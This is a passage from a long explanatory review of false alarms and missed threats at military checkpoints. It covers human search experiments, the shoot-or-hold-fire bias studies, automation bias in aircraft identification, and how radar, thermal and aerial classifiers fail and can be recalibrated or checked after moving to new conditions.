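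| Weapons in training bags | Same weapons after the move | New weapons after the move | New weapons, equal number seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 71% hits, 8% false alarms | 72% hits, 42% false alarms | 69% hits, 33% false alarms |
| 50% | 78% hits, 4% false alarms | 56% hits, 19% false alarms | 59% hits, 20% false alarms |
| 20% | 72% hits, 2% false alarms | 48% hits, 17% false alarms | 61% hits, 16% false alarms |

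(For the 17 percent figure, a table in the study gives 2 percent instead, but only 17 percent fits the d′ it reports.)

The change in base rate did little harm by itself. When the weapons were the same as in training, the groups' false alarm rates did not differ significantly. With new weapons, students were much worse at telling armed bags from harmless ones (d′ fell from between 2.0 and 2.6 to about 1), and the training base rate then had a large effect on false alarms. Students who had seen a weapon in every training bag flagged a third or more of the harmless bags.

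In the last column, the students' thresholds also imply that those trained at 20 percent behaved as though a miss were about 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and those trained at 100 percent as though it were about four times as bad. The instructions gave them no reason to value the errors differently. The ratios are rough because they come from group averages of 11 or 12 people.

The infantry near Najaf, who went from their first battle to a checkpoint in less than two days, were in a similar position to the group trained at 100 percent. That group had never searched a harmless bag, so its members had the wrong expectations and no practice in recognising harmless bags. Soldiers fresh from combat may have both problems, and correcting their expectations would not give them practice in recognising people who pose no threat.

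Less extreme experience can also affect later decisions. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, reports that the base rate and feedback in one set of images had persistent effects. Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010) quotes an account of an experiment in which false alarms rose when 98 percent of simulated bags contained a target. A short trial period in the new setting, with feedback and many harmless cases, therefore seems a sensible precaution for guards, though the students in Madhavan's experiment kept making false alarms in such a setting for at least 100 bags.

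### Shoot or hold fire

Searchers can usually take a few seconds over an image. In 2002, the psychologist Joshua Correll and colleagues published a study using a video game that gave players less than a second. A man appeared against an everyday background, holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone, and the player had to shoot or hold fire. Half of the Black men and half of the white men were armed.

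Shooting an armed man earned 10 points, and failing to shoot him lost 40. Holding fire against an unarmed man earned 5 points, and shooting him lost 20. A miss was 50 points worse than a hit, and a false alarm was 25 points worse than correctly holding fire, so the penalty for a miss was twice as large. With half of the men armed, the best policy was to shoot anyone with more than a one in three chance of having a gun.

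Players were quicker to shoot armed men if they were Black, and quicker to hold fire against unarmed men if they were white. Under a tighter deadline, they shot more unarmed Black men than unarmed white men. They could tell guns from other objects about equally well for both groups, but had a lower threshold for shooting Black men. Since race was unrelated to who was armed in the game, no difference in base rates could justify the lower threshold. Gregory's review of military incident reports could not isolate the effect of stereotypes in this way.

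Later results are mixed. In 2007, Correll's group found that police officers showed the racial difference in speed but not the difference in threshold seen in members of the public. A 2015 meta-analysis of 42 studies by Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin found small racial differences in speed and threshold, but no reliable overall difference in how often players shot unarmed men. In 2016, Lois James and colleagues tested 80 police officers in a more realistic video simulator and found that they were slower to shoot armed suspects who were Black. The bias in the original game is therefore real, but it is a poor predictor of what trained people will do elsewhere.

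Half the men in the game are also armed, a far higher share than at a checkpoint. If one man in 1,000 were armed and the points stayed the same, players would need evidence about 1,000 times as strong before shooting. The game can't show how well people make that adjustment.

### Why did soldiers raise so many false alarms?

In most search experiments, people miss rare targets and raise few false alarms. At checkpoints in Iraq and Afghanistan, attackers were rare and soldiers shot many harmless people. Both findings can be true because the experiments report rates and the military files contain counts.

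Suppose a guard on the quiet road from the earlier example, where 10 of every 10,000 vehicles are threats, raises the threshold as far as Wolfe's searchers did, from 2.10 to about 3.05. The false alarm rate falls from 1.8 percent to about 0.1 percent, and the guard misses 85 percent of the threats. For every 10,000 vehicles, he still raises about 11 false alarms and catches only one or two threats. A guard can therefore set the threshold much too high and still be wrong in most of his alarms. The records can't show the soldiers' false alarm rate because nobody counted the vehicles that passed.

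This can't be the whole explanation. Soldiers in the Afghan reports escalated force nearly every time a driver did not comply, which doesn't suggest that months of harmless traffic had raised their threshold for judging a driver to be a threat.

Ambiguous cues are the best-supported further reason. Something that looks like a gun in a suitcase is nearly always a gun, but most of the drivers who ignored soldiers' signals were harmless. The students in Madhavan's experiment raised far more false alarms when the evidence was weaker because the weapons were unfamiliar, even though the base rate after the move was the same.

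Feedback may also have made soldiers more lenient, meaning readier to judge a car a threat. Guards learn that threats are rare as car after car passes without exploding, just as participants learn from feedback in the laboratory. But guards also hear about misses at every other checkpoint, and those are much more memorable. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment by Kunar and colleagues in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too lenient, even though cancers were rare. Radio alerts about car bombs, like the two the soldiers received before they shot Nicola Calipari, could have a similar effect. No experiment has tested this on soldiers at a checkpoint.

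Soldiers themselves cite fear for their own lives as the explanation. *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* offers some support. People watched a stream of televisions and telephones and judged which kind of factory they were in. One of the two kinds was undesirable for them. Those who felt under threat needed weaker evidence to conclude that they were in the undesirable factory, but not to conclude that they were in the desirable one. This suggests that people under threat are more ready to believe bad news in particular, which fits a soldier who expects a bomb. But the support is limited, because the factory game is very different from judging whether a car contains a bomb.

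*No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* (2024) tested whether searchers would be less likely to overlook rare snakes than rare rabbits, and found no sign of an advantage for threats. The snakes were only pictures, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of real danger.

Caruso and colleagues found that deadlines made no reliable difference to how far rare targets shifted the threshold. But search experiments with deadlines can't settle how time pressure affects a guard. When time ran out in Madhavan's task, the computer recorded that the searcher had seen no weapon, so delay produced misses. A soldier who runs out of time with a car in front of him may shoot instead.

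### Advice about friendly and enemy aircraft

A machine could in principle correct a guard's poor sense of the base rate. It could also add errors if people accept its advice when it is wrong, which is called automation bias. Rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine is called algorithm aversion. Either tendency can lead to deaths. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the computer system on the USS *Vincennes* had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian before the crew shot it down.

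Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on this subject in a military setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They had about 9,000 adults in nine countries judge whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

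In most rounds, the person then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing it. They also decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was correct only about half the time.

People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts a first answer about half the time, so they switched in at most 46 percent of the rounds where the advice contradicted them. They had little reason to trust their own judgment, because on average they had got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing. Someone who believed the system was thoroughly tested, as described, could reasonably have followed its advice every time.

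Horowitz and Kahn focus on how willingness to switch varied with knowledge and experience of AI. When the adviser was an algorithm, the estimated switching rate was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, 25 percent among those with a little more, and 16 percent among those with the most. They interpret this as aversion, then overreliance, then a better balance as background in AI increases.

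The curve alone can't establish that, because a switch may correct an error or introduce one. By the same reasoning, the experts, who switched least, could be the most averse. Better evidence comes from people who had done badly in practice. Of these people, those with little background in AI corrected a mistake in only about half of the switches that followed the algorithm's advice, and introduced one in the rest. Those with the most background corrected a mistake in nearly 70 percent.

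People also changed their answers more often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested. Those with perfect practice scores changed their answers about 20 percent of the time for a well-tested algorithm and 16 percent for an unfinished one. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible when the description is accurate. But the description said that the testing covered "these conditions", which may no longer be true after a system moves to a new context, even if people still regard it as well tested.

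### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To see who followed bad advice, they looked at the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the aircraft against a guide.

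| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were right | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all AI-advised easy rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of all AI-advised easy rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Even the second pair of figures understates how often wrong advice led people to give up a right answer, because some people who received wrong advice had already made the same mistake. If first answers were about as accurate as practice answers, members of the public who started out right and then received wrong advice gave up the right answer about 35 percent of the time, and cadets did so about 10 percent of the time. By these rough estimates, the gap between the public and cadets is larger than the published percentages suggest.

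The last row of the table probably overstates algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues conclude that such aversion was equally common in both groups and much more common than automation bias. About half of the AI advice was right, so an aversion rate of 45 percent of all rounds would mean that people rejected correct advice about nine times out of ten. A rate that high is plausible only if it counts people who had no reason to switch because their first answer already agreed with the advice. The number of rounds analysed supports this explanation, because it is about what one would expect if the analysis included every easy round with AI advice, even when the advice matched the person's first answer.

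The cadets' resistance to wrong advice is more convincing, and it remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. Military training may not be the cause, though, because cadets differ from other young people in many ways, and AI became much more familiar in the three years between the two surveys. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove the role of training.

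The stakes were also very low. Cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1 percent of their course for completing the survey, and no lives depended on their answers. A frightened or exhausted officer might rely on the machine more, or might trust only what he sees himself. Participants judged still pictures and received no further information while they decided, whereas a real operator can often watch an aircraft's course or call someone.

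The design also leaves out a kind of automation bias that matters a great deal when threats are rare, which is overlooking an enemy because the machine gave no alert. People could not revise their answers in the rounds without advice, so the experiment could not show how often they would make this mistake. A guard who relies on a detector to raise the alarm will miss a new kind of bomb if the detector fails to recognise it. Airport explosives detectors can also mislead people by highlighting a harmless part of a bag while the real threat is somewhere else in it. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues call these errors miscues in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*.

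The aircraft experiments also didn't give participants the chance to get used to a reliable machine. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Operators who have seen a machine perform well in one place could therefore be less prepared for its mistakes in the next.

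### Relying on a machine where it does worse

Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* that people in a study by Chiang and Yin relied on a model more when it was working on unfamiliar data, even though it performed worse there.

One possible reason is that cases unlike the training data are also harder for people, so they look to the machine for help when its advice is least useful. If so, telling operators to use their own judgment in unfamiliar conditions will not be enough. They would also need a warning that conditions have changed and a way to check the machine's answer independently.

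Lai and colleagues also describe work by Liu and colleagues on predicting reoffending and people's professions. That work suggested that a person and a model together are more likely to outperform either alone when the data are unfamiliar than when they are familiar. This is because the model gets worse on unfamiliar data and is easier to beat, so the finding doesn't mean that the team itself performs better.

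Lai and colleagues had people decide in advance where to trust a model, instead of reviewing its decisions one by one. They asked 240 online workers to write keyword rules for a program that detects abusive comments. The program could act only on comments that contained one of the chosen words. When the comments resembled the program's training data, the rules and the program together flagged abuse more precisely than either did alone.

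On unfamiliar comments, the rules still made the program more precise, but not enough to beat simple keyword rules without AI. Lai and colleagues had also tried a version of their model on a real Reddit forum, where the moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised too many false alarms. Moderators can do that after a few days of wrongly flagged comments, but at a checkpoint, several people could die before anyone discovered the problem. Someone would therefore need to test the model on local traffic before the guards acted on its alarms.

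## Tests of machine classifiers in unfamiliar conditions, and of ways to correct them

Researchers can measure how a move between settings affects a classifier by testing the same program in both. Few published tests involve real threats. Most use vehicle types, drones or land cover as stand-ins, so they are better evidence of how recognition fails than of how many people a particular system would endanger.

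### A missile detector that stayed confident

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, relayed in December 2021 by Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ukraine defense*, describes a US Air Force test of an experimental target recognition program. The program had learned to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed it at a slant, and it performed well in ideal conditions. The Air Force then had it look for several missiles in data from a second sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25 percent of the time but assigned its answers 90 percent confidence.

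The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change caused the errors. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result, did not say how many of the errors were misses and how many were false alarms. He blamed the training data, and was more worried by the program's high confidence than by its low accuracy. An operator who relied on the program's confidence would have expected one answer in ten to be wrong, but seven or eight in ten were.

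Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, attributes failures like this to training data with too many images from one vantage point. The armed forces often have a lot of overhead imagery but very little from other angles, and an enemy's missiles are much harder to photograph than pedestrians.

### How much of a radar score comes from the vehicle?

Later experiments changed one condition at a time. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, studied networks that identify vehicles in radar images. A modern network was right 99 percent of the time on MSTAR, a set of images of ten military vehicles that has been the main benchmark for over 25 years. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, so that only a thin frame of ground remained, and retrained the network. It was still right 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent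 for guessing.

The ground around each type of vehicle must therefore have been distinctive in some way. A network can use this as a cue, and doing so will raise its score on test images from the same collection. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 98 percent on MSTAR, but without a similar check, nobody can tell how much of that accuracy comes from recognizing the vehicles themselves.

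A newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, shows 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained networks on two simple scenes and tested them on three cluttered ones:

| What the network could see | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

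Random guessing would be right 2.5 percent of the time. Hiding the background raised accuracy in the new scenes by 8 points, so the background had been causing some of the network's errors. Even with the background hidden, accuracy was 64 points lower in the new scenes than in the old ones. The surroundings may still account for some of this loss, because a typical vehicle filled only about a third of the visible square, which was 80 pixels wide.

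The figures for the training scenes are probably too high. Images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, so the network had probably seen close copies of the test images. The figures for new scenes don't directly measure dangerous mistakes, since confusing one van with another may do no harm. Together, the figures show that a network can score near 97 percent in its training scenes and still recognise fewer than a quarter of the same vehicles elsewhere.

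Shaya also varied the radar's downward angle, while keeping the amount of training data fixed. Networks identified 83 to 89 percent of vehicles correctly when trained and tested at the same angle. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 percent when it was 30 degrees away, and 26 percent when it was 45 degrees away. A difference in angle alone could therefore account for much of the Air Force result. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains that even a small change in angle can alter which parts of a target reflect the radar most strongly.

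### New cameras and cloudy skies

A change of camera can cause similar errors. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) tested copies of a widely used object detector trained on different collections of thermal images, which record heat instead of visible light. The copy trained on the largest collection, CST, missed 54 percent of the drones in that collection's test set, and 3 percent of its detections were false. It missed 99.9 percent of the drones in a collection filmed from the air and shown in artificial colours, where 98 percent of its detections were false.

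That move changed the viewpoint, the scenery and the colours all at once. A third collection, Hamburg2, comes closer to isolating the effect of changing cameras, because two cameras filmed the same flights from different viewpoints. Detectors were scored from 0 to 1 on how well they found drones without raising false alarms. On images from the second camera, a detector trained on the first scored 0.61, nearly as high as the 0.63 of a detector trained on the second. On images from the first camera, a detector trained on the second scored only 0.46, compared with 0.69 for a detector trained on the first. Successful transfer from one camera to another therefore doesn't show that transfer in the opposite direction will work.

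A classifier moved to a new dataset can perform better than one trained on that dataset. On Hamburg2, the detector trained on CST missed 64 percent of the drones, while the one trained on Hamburg2 missed 76 percent. CST had more than twice as many training images, and its scenes were more varied. The Hamburg2 detector was also tested in an unfamiliar setting, since its training images showed a harbour and its test images showed a university campus.

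A detector's miss rate can vary as much within one collection as between collections, and an average hides this. Within CST, the detector missed 12 percent of drones in scenes with water and 68 percent in urban scenes. It missed 38 percent of drones whose temperature stood out from the background and 65 percent of those about as warm as their surroundings. A buyer who knew only the overall miss rate would overestimate how well the detector works in cities.

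*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration as well as accuracy in 16 image encoders, the parts of a network that turn a picture into numbers. It tested them on recognising types of land and scenery in aerial and satellite images, first clear and then with five grades of artificial cloud. Average accuracy fell from 84 percent on clear images to 34 percent at the third grade and 15 percent at the fifth.

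The measure of calibration was the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. On clear images, this gap was less than 4 percentage points, and encoders trained on satellite or aerial images were as accurate and as well calibrated as those trained on everyday photographs. At the third grade of cloud, the gap was 40 points for the satellite and aerial encoders and 24 points for the others, nearly always because the models were too confident.

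Some of the loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because no classifier can identify what solid cloud hides in an image, but a well-calibrated one would report lower confidence. The artificial cloud was also a more severe change than many real moves between deployment contexts. Lehmann and colleagues cite a benchmark called EarthShift, in which eight models lost roughly 15 to 20 percent of their performance when the place, period or sensor was new.

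Tests on clear images were also a poor guide to which model would be best calibrated under cloud. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

### General-purpose vision-language models

Models that handle both pictures and text have usually trained on a much wider range of images than a dedicated drone or radar detector, so they might be easier to move to new settings. The evidence so far is mixed. In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, Tsourveloudis (2026) tested five detectors, which search for whatever a user describes in words, on 3,592 aerial images. The detectors had trained mainly on ground-level photographs and received no further training. The best, OWLv2, found 25 percent of the objects, and 69 percent of its detections were false.

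Another detector, Grounding DINO, found only 218 of about 86,600 objects when it had to search for all 80 categories at once. It found 3,409 when Tsourveloudis gave it a list of the categories in each picture and asked about them one at a time, but nobody can supply such a list in the field. Adding the words "Aerial view of" to each request made 93 percent of its detections correct, but it found only 2 percent of the objects. In signal detection terms, the new wording gave a very strict threshold.

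These detectors are small compared with the leading general models, which do much better on pictures but still score lower on them than on text. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) scores models on how reliably they succeed over repeated attempts. The nine best models scored 83 to 97 percent on families of text-only tasks and 64 to 89 percent on families that included images. The gap was only 8 points for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62 percent on vision tasks. These scores compare kinds of task, so they don't measure what happens when a model moves between deployment contexts.

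*Front-to-Back* (2026) comes closer to testing a change of viewpoint. It used recordings from South Africa to test whether seven vision-language models could match a vehicle seen from the front with the same vehicle seen later from behind. With pictures cropped to the vehicle, the best model chose correctly 77 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Models also struggle with degraded pictures. In *RRS-10K* (2026), which tests models on rare scenes in satellite and aerial images, the best score on partly hidden scenes was 82 percent, and many models scored 60 percent or less. Yet several models correctly rejected descriptions of absent objects more than 98 percent of the time.

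*OODBench* (2026) points out that widely used tests of these models mainly cover familiar kinds of data. A high score may therefore reveal little about how a model will perform in a new deployment context.

### Retraining on local data

The obvious remedy is to retrain the classifier on examples from the new setting. Lenhard and colleagues' results support this, since the detector's performance on CST depended much more on its training images than on the model's design or size. Its score ranged from 0.13 to 0.75 with different training data, but only from 0.65 to 0.76 across seven models.

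Retraining needs labelled local examples of both threats and harmless cases. Harmless cases are easy to collect at a checkpoint, but attacks are rare. An experiment by Shaya suggests that adding a lopsided set of new examples can make a classifier worse at identifying the types missing from that set. He trained networks on images of all 40 types of vehicle at one angle, and of 30 of those types at a second angle 45 degrees steeper. At the steeper angle, the networks correctly named 9 percent of images of the ten missing types. Networks trained without any images from that angle correctly named 22 percent.

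The networks seem to have learned that any image from the steeper angle must show one of the 30 vehicle types they had seen from that angle. When shown types they had not seen from that angle, they labeled 90 percent of the images as one of those 30. They correctly labeled 69 percent of the vehicles that did belong to the 30 types, so a user who checked only those would have thought the update had worked.

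A checkpoint classifier could fail in the same way. If its developers added thousands of harmless local vehicles to its training data, but all its examples of attacks still came from another country, it might learn that anything that looks local is harmless and miss local attackers. This is an inference, because Shaya's networks were identifying types of civilian vehicles, but it is a good reason to retest the hit rate as well as the false alarm rate after retraining.

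Developers can fill gaps in training data with artificial images. Defense One reports that researchers increasingly do so for military targets, although Shaya warns that simulated radar images still differ from real ones. Developers can also let the classifier label new data itself, but its mistakes then become training examples and can accumulate. Narrow training can also leave a model poor at answering new questions. After the MSTAR language-vision model had learned to describe military vehicles, its developers asked it simple new questions, such as whether a vehicle had wheels or tracks, and it nearly always answered with one of the captions it had learned.

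### Recalibration

Recalibration changes the probabilities a classifier outputs, but not the evidence it uses. If only the base rate has changed, the correction for prior shift is enough. For other changes, the system's owners have to compare the probabilities with cases whose true class is known.

Temperature scaling, a common method, divides the model's raw scores by a constant chosen so that the resulting probabilities fit a set of labelled cases. For a classifier with two possible answers, the raw score can be the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1 and a score of 2.94. Dividing the score by 2 gives 1.47, which is a probability of 81 percent. The vehicles keep the same ranking from most to least suspicious, so the ROC curve stays the same.

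The labelled cases used for the correction have to come from the new setting. Lehmann and colleagues chose the constant using 400 clear images, as an owner would before deployment. At the third grade of cloud, the calibration gap of the models trained on satellite or aerial images was 40.0 points before the correction and 40.3 points after it. Averaging the answers of five separately trained classifiers on top of each encoder helped somewhat at that grade but still left large errors. A more elaborate statistical method roughly halved the gap under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

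Recalibrating the Air Force program with local labels would have lowered its reported confidence from 90 to about 25 percent. An operator would then have known not to rely on it, but it would still have been wrong three times in four.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system can also check whether an input resembles its training data before anyone acts on the classifier's answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews such checks. It begins with the operational design domain, the conditions in which developers have committed to showing that a system is safe. A Chinese road sign is outside the domain of a self-driving car built for Europe, and a written list of approved conditions would catch it. The list would miss a rare European sign, which is inside the domain but may still be unfamiliar because few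 of the training images contained one.

Many automatic checks for unfamiliar inputs look for low confidence, or for an internal representation far from those of the training images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither is the same as unfamiliarity. A classifier may have low confidence about a familiar driver who brakes a little late, because attackers and harmless people both do that. It may also have high confidence about something unlike its training data, as the missile program did. They conclude that larger models and more training data do not remove this problem.

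A radar operator usually knows the angle from which an image was taken. To avoid the problem, Shaya proposes comparing that angle with the closest angle in the training images of each candidate vehicle, and sending the case to an analyst when the gap is large. This rule needs no new network and would probably have caught the Air Force failure. It would not catch a change of scenery at a familiar angle, though, and Shaya has not tested it.

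Researchers also disagree about what such a check should reject. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes the view that a good classifier should cope with every change in appearance, and that checks should reject only new kinds of object. It argues instead that some changes remove the information a classifier needs, which makes a confident answer unjustified. Heavy cloud is an example. But a check that rejected every change in appearance could send all the traffic at a new checkpoint to the guards, which would be safe only if they had time to deal with it.

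Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) point out in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* that even if a check could identify every unfamiliar input, the classifier would still make its usual mistakes on familiar ones. *TrustLoRA* (2025) cites findings that popular checks for unfamiliar inputs can make those mistakes harder to spot.

These checks would not detect a pure prior shift. On the quiet road in the earlier example, each vehicle looks just like those on the busy road, so the checks would give no warning that the predictive value had fallen from 74 to 2.5 percent.

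### Abstention

With abstention, the classifier answers only when its confidence is above a cut-off and passes every other case to a person or a slower check. Liang and colleagues describe the result in terms of coverage, the share of cases that the classifier answers, and selection risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. A stricter cut-off lowers coverage and, if the confidence scores are reliable, also lowers selection risk.

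The best cut-off depends on how bad it is to pass a case on, compared with making an error. If passing a case on is a fifth as bad, the classifier should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong is above 20 percent. The missile program's reported confidence implied a 10 percent chance of error, so it would have answered under this rule. Its actual error rate was about 75 percent, so it should have abstained every time.

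Lehmann and colleagues found the same weakness in their cloud tests. Dropping the 10 percent of answers with the lowest confidence improved accuracy on clear images, but the benefit shrank to nothing as the images got worse. Little improvement was possible in this test, because at 34 percent accuracy, even a perfect choice of which tenth to drop could have raised accuracy only to 38 percent. However, a broader measure covering every possible cut-off also became about five times worse between clear images and the third grade of cloud.

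For vision-language models, agreement between repeated answers may be a better signal than stated probability. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared models that answered directly with models that first reasoned step by step. Reasoning usually made the probability attached to an answer less reliable, and in one case the calibration gap grew from about 5 to 20 points. But agreement between repeated answers became a more reliable guide in all 16 comparisons. The questions included visual mathematics problems, which are very different from threat detection. A model that is misled by the same background every time could also repeat the same wrong answer.

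Abstaining also requires someone who can take over the uncertain cases. In *Front-to-Back*, people were much better than the models at matching vehicles, so it would make sense to pass uncertain matches to a person. A guard who receives a case when the car is 50 metres away can help much less. If there is no time for a second look, the system's default action decides what happens, so abstaining on a vehicle amounts to waving it through or treating it as a threat.

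### Estimating errors without labels

After a move, the owners may have thousands of new inputs but no record of which ones were threats. The simplest way to estimate accuracy is then to average the classifier's confidence. If the average is 95 percent, they assume the classifier is right 95 percent of the time.

Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, tested this and other methods on 71 recordings from a radar monitoring buoys and ships off the Chinese coast. The recordings come from three days in November 2022, when the sea grew rougher and calmer. They trained eight detectors, each on part of a single recording, then used every method to estimate each detector's error rate on the other 70 and compared the estimates with the true error rates.

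When the detectors only had to detect whether a target was present, estimates from confidence-based methods were wrong by an average of 27 to 32 percentage points. This average gives equal weight to recordings with high and low error rates. The estimates were worst when the detectors were failing badly, because their confidence stayed high as they made more mistakes. A monitoring system built on these methods would therefore have been least likely to raise an alarm when the detectors were performing worst.

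Two new methods reduced the average error to about 4 and 2 points. They compare the detector's answers with the share of targets in its training data, rather than relying on its confidence. Suppose that 10 percent of the training examples were targets, and that in rough seas the detector labels 40 percent of new examples as targets, with near-total confidence in each answer. Its average confidence implies almost no mistakes. The new methods assume that the true share is still 10 percent, so at least 30 percent of the answers must be wrong.

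That assumption is reasonable for a radar that stays in one place and tracks the same buoys, but it fails when the base rate changes. If a perfect classifier moved from the busy road, where 10 percent of vehicles are threats, to the quiet road, it would correctly flag 0.1 percent of the vehicles there. The first of the new methods would still estimate its error rate at 9.9 percent.

These methods also offer little protection against missed threats when threats are rare. If one vehicle in 1,000 is a threat, missing every threat adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall error rate. An estimate that is typically wrong by 2 points can't detect this, even when its assumption holds. The methods could still be useful for noticing a large increase in false alarms.

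### Estimating the base rate from the number of alarms

The opposite approach is to assume that the classifier's hit rate and false alarm rate have stayed the same, and to work out the new base rate from the number of alarms. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) develops this idea with the example of a program that predicts pneumonia. If the program suddenly flags far more patients, but the disease still looks the same, pneumonia has probably become more common.

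Let p be the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate. The share of vehicles that the classifier flags, q, is made up of flagged threats and flagged harmless vehicles:

q = pH + (1 − p)F

Solving for p gives:

p = (q − F) ÷ (H − F)

In the running example, H is 0.461 and F is 0.0179. Suppose the classifier flags 225 of 10,000 vehicles on a new road, so q is 0.0225. Then p is 0.0046 ÷ 0.4431, or about 1 percent. By this estimate, about 104 of the vehicles are threats, and the classifier has flagged 48 of them along with 177 harmless ones.

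But 225 alarms could also come from a road with no threats. The false alarm rate would only have to rise from 1.79 to 2.25 percent, which would happen if harmless drivers' scores rose by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, perhaps because they braked slightly later on a wet road. The formula would still give an estimate of one threat per 100 vehicles.

A commander who acted on that estimate and considered a miss 111 times as bad as a false alarm would lower the threshold from 2.10 to about 0.94, the best value for a base rate of 1 percent. On the road with no threats, false alarms would then rise from 225 to about 2,000 per 10,000 vehicles. Putting the new alarm count into the formula with the old error rates would make the road look even more dangerous.

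*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) contrasts this method with one that assumes the classifier's probabilities keep their meaning after a move. On the busy road, 74 percent of flagged vehicles were threats, and so were 5.7 percent of the vehicles that the classifier passed over. If both percentages still held on the new road, 225 alarms would imply a much higher base rate:

| What the analyst assumes about the new road | Base rate implied by 225 alarms in 10,000 vehicles |
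|---|---|
| Threats and harmless vehicles each look as before | 1.0% |
| Flagged and unflagged vehicles are as likely to be threats as before | 7.3% |
| Harmless vehicles look slightly more suspicious and there are no threats | 0% |

The first assumption usually makes more sense at a checkpoint, because being an attacker affects how someone drives, much as a disease causes symptoms. But no one can tell from the number of alarms which assumption is right. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) simulated changes in the relationship between cues and classes, and every estimation method it tested became less accurate as the changes grew.

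Chance adds further uncertainty when threats are rare. A base rate of 0.1 percent would add only about four alarms per 10,000 vehicles to the 179 expected with no threats. Even if H and F were known exactly, an analyst would need about 340,000 vehicles, or nearly two years of traffic at 500 vehicles a day, to distinguish that excess clearly from chance.

Searching some of the flagged vehicles is much quicker. If the 1 percent estimate were right, about 21 percent of flagged vehicles would be threats, and the chance of finding none in 13 random searches would be less than 5 percent. Thirteen searches that found no threats would be good evidence against the estimate, provided that a search reliably reveals a threat. Analysts may have no comparable check for a target they see only from the air.

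### How much local evidence does a check need?

A few labelled cases are enough to reveal a very large failure. A program that is right 90 percent of the time will get five or fewer out of ten right only about once in 600 attempts. The Air Force program, at 25 percent accuracy, would have done that badly on ten labelled overhead images 98 percent of the time.

Showing that an error is rare takes far more evidence. If the true false alarm rate is F, the chance that n harmless encounters produce no false alarm is (1 − F)ⁿ. With a rate of 1 in 10,000 and 30,000 encounters, this chance is about 5 percent. A test with no false alarms in 30,000 harmless encounters therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000. Likewise, if the hit rate is H, the chance of detecting seven attacks out of seven is H⁷, which is 5 percent when H is about 65 percent. A test with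 that result shows, with the same confidence, only that the hit rate is at least about 65 percent.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Encounters needed if the classifier makes no errors |
|---|---|
| False alarm rate below 1 in 100 | 299 harmless |
| False alarm rate below 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 harmless |
| False alarm rate below 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 harmless |
| Hit rate above 65% | 7 attacks |
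| Hit rate above 90% | 29 attacks |
| Hit rate above 99% | 299 attacks |

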